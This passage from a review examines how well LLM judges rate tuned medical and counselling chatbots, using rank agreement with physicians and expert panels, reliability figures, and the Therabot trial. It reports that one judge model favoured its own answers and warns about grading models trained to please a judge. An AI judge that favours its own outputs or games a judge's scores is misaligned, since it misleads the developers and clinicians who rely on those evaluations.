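Because experts are expensive, many of the studies of tuned tutors and counsellors used an LLM judge for some or all of their results. Feng and colleagues tested this substitute by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians judged.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table shows the average tau over the five criteria.

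| Judge | Agreement with the physicians' ranking (tau) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| All three judges combined | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians had ranked them last. The LLM judges also reported wider margins between systems than the physicians did. Combining the three judges didn't help. They generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but were unreliable about the rest of the order. With only four systems, one swapped pair changes tau by a third. The judges also ran with reasoning at its lowest setting, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

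#### Counselling

Language models still had trouble judging counselling, even at their highest available reasoning setting. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025; August 2026 version) compared four such judges with 15 counselling experts. All rated 18 Japanese sessions in which one model counselled another. In six sessions, the counsellor was GPT-4 Turbo with only a short instruction. In the other twelve, it was GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus with a structured prompt that set out the stages of the conversation and required two reflections on the client's words before each question. The table gives average scores for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

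| Rater | GPT-4 Turbo, short prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

Every judge gave far higher scores than the experts did. That alone would do little harm in a comparison between two models, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 also rated the GPT-4 Turbo sessions with the short prompt above those with the other prompt, while the experts had rated them much lower. A developer who relied on either judge's overall score would have discarded the better prompt.

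The same judges did better on three narrower qualities. All four agreed with the experts that the structured prompt made GPT-4 Turbo more empathetic, more of a partner to the client, and better at drawing out the client's own reasons to change. Claude Opus 4.8's scores for the last two were also close to the experts' on average. This fits the *VERA-MH* results, where LLM judges using the narrow safety checklist agreed with clinicians at least as well as clinicians agreed with each other.

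A judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. When Kiuchi and colleagues ran each judge three times, some of its scores hardly changed between runs, with an ICC as high as 0.96. But the judges' explanations often praised a respectful tone and rapid planning in sessions where the experts saw premature advice and little emotional depth.

Individual experts' ratings were not very reliable either. On four of the five scales, the ICC for a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26. Averaging the ratings of the eight to ten experts in each session gives a more reliable score, but one or two experts would have been a poor standard for evaluating the judges. The simulated clients also seldom resisted the counsellor, which made some skills hard to observe.

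*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports that LLM judges' scores for 1,000 counselling conversations broadly followed human ratings but were higher. Vu and colleagues' LLM judges gave almost perfect scores to a sample of the training conversations. Even the best judge's scores correlated only moderately with the therapists' ratings, which themselves had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.45.

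*Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports closer agreement between GPT-4o and two raters with psychology training. But the raters' scores had fluctuated in a pilot study, so they instead ranked four models over 30 conversations, discussing each conversation until they agreed. GPT-4o was also one of the four models it ranked.

An LLM judge is therefore most useful for narrow questions that experts have already answered on a sample of the same material. It is least trustworthy for rating overall quality and for grading a model trained to get high scores from that judge, as several of the tuned tutors and counsellors were.

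### Outcomes for clients

Experts who approve of a reply are predicting that it will help. Few studies have checked such predictions for tuned models. The best-known exception is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned on therapy conversations written by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

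Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Participants with anxiety or a risk of eating disorders also improved more with the chatbot. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, the difference is good evidence that offering Therabot helped these people more than asking them to wait.

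The Therabot trial compared people using a fine-tuned model with people on a waiting list, so its result is not evidence that the fine-tuning helped. Unlike those on the waiting list, the Therabot users had something to talk to at any hour, spent time putting their troubles into words, and knew that they were receiving treatment and could expect to feel better. An untuned model with a good prompt would have provided all of this as well. It might have done just as well, done worse, or even caused harm, but the trial did not test one.

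There is no evidence of this kind for the clinical tools. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works, and thinks nobody expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself.

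To show that fine-tuning itself improves outcomes, a trial would have to randomly assign people to the tuned model or to the model it was tuned from, with an equally careful prompt. The trial would have to be large, because outcomes probably differ much less between two competent chatbots than between a chatbot and a waiting list. Researchers need about 25 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and about 390 for a difference of 0.2. A university with several thousand first-year students could run such a trial of its own advising chatbot and count how many students missed the drop deadline under each model.
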